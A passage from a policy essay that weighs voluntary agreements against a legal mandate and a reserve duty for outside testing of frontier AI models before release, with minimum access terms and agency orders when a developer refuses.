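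This support weakens the objection that a mandate would drive away the companies that now cooperate, since they are among those asking for one. But it is not conclusive, because the proposals might suit large companies for the same reasons that worry critics of regulation. The Future of Life Institute also found that public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' positions on actual legislation.

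There is little direct evidence that a mandate would work better than agreement. No country has required outside testing of every frontier model for long enough to compare the results, and the European Commission has had the power to order access only since August. New York City's experience with hiring tools suggests that a weak audit law achieves little. A mandate would plausibly do better than agreement if the law guarantees enough time and deep access, and ensures that bad results go to someone who can act on them. This is much less plausible if the law only requires developers to hire an auditor.

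### A duty held in reserve

Legislators could also leave testing to agreement as long as it works and create a legal duty that applies when a developer refuses. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued more generally that regulators should begin with persuasion and move to penalties only if it fails, and that persuasion works better when everyone knows the penalties are available. The European Commission describes its approach to AI developers in similar terms, and Hassabis's proposal would start the same way.

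Under such a law, a developer could choose any qualified evaluator and negotiate its own terms, as long as those terms met a legal minimum. It could keep an arrangement as open as the one between Anthropic and METR. A public agency would step in if the developer had no agreement, ended a test early or kept a serious finding from the authorities. Since most leading companies already accept testing, the agency would need to order it only occasionally, which would save scarce expertise and give officials fewer opportunities to abuse their power.

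The duty would have to include some obligations for every large developer. An agency cannot respond to a refusal it does not know about, so developers would have to give notice of a new model some weeks before releasing it or using it widely inside the company. The law would also have to define refusal by setting minimum terms for access, because few developers will openly say no, but many might offer five days when the evaluator needs twenty. Those terms would largely determine when the reserve duty applied, and if legislators set them very high, it would amount to an ordinary mandate.

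American developers already negotiate under threat, because Jeffrey Kessler warned them in July about his bureau's power to restrict their models. A reserve duty, by contrast, would state in advance what counts as refusal, what the agency may order and where the developer can appeal.

Suppose this law had applied to the developer that shut out its tester on day ten, after the finding about the power grid. If the developer had a legitimate reason, such as a leak by the tester, it could have brought in another qualified evaluator within a day or two, and the agency would not have needed to act. If it admitted nobody, the agency could have ordered it to provide the remaining twenty days of access and to hold the release until they were over.
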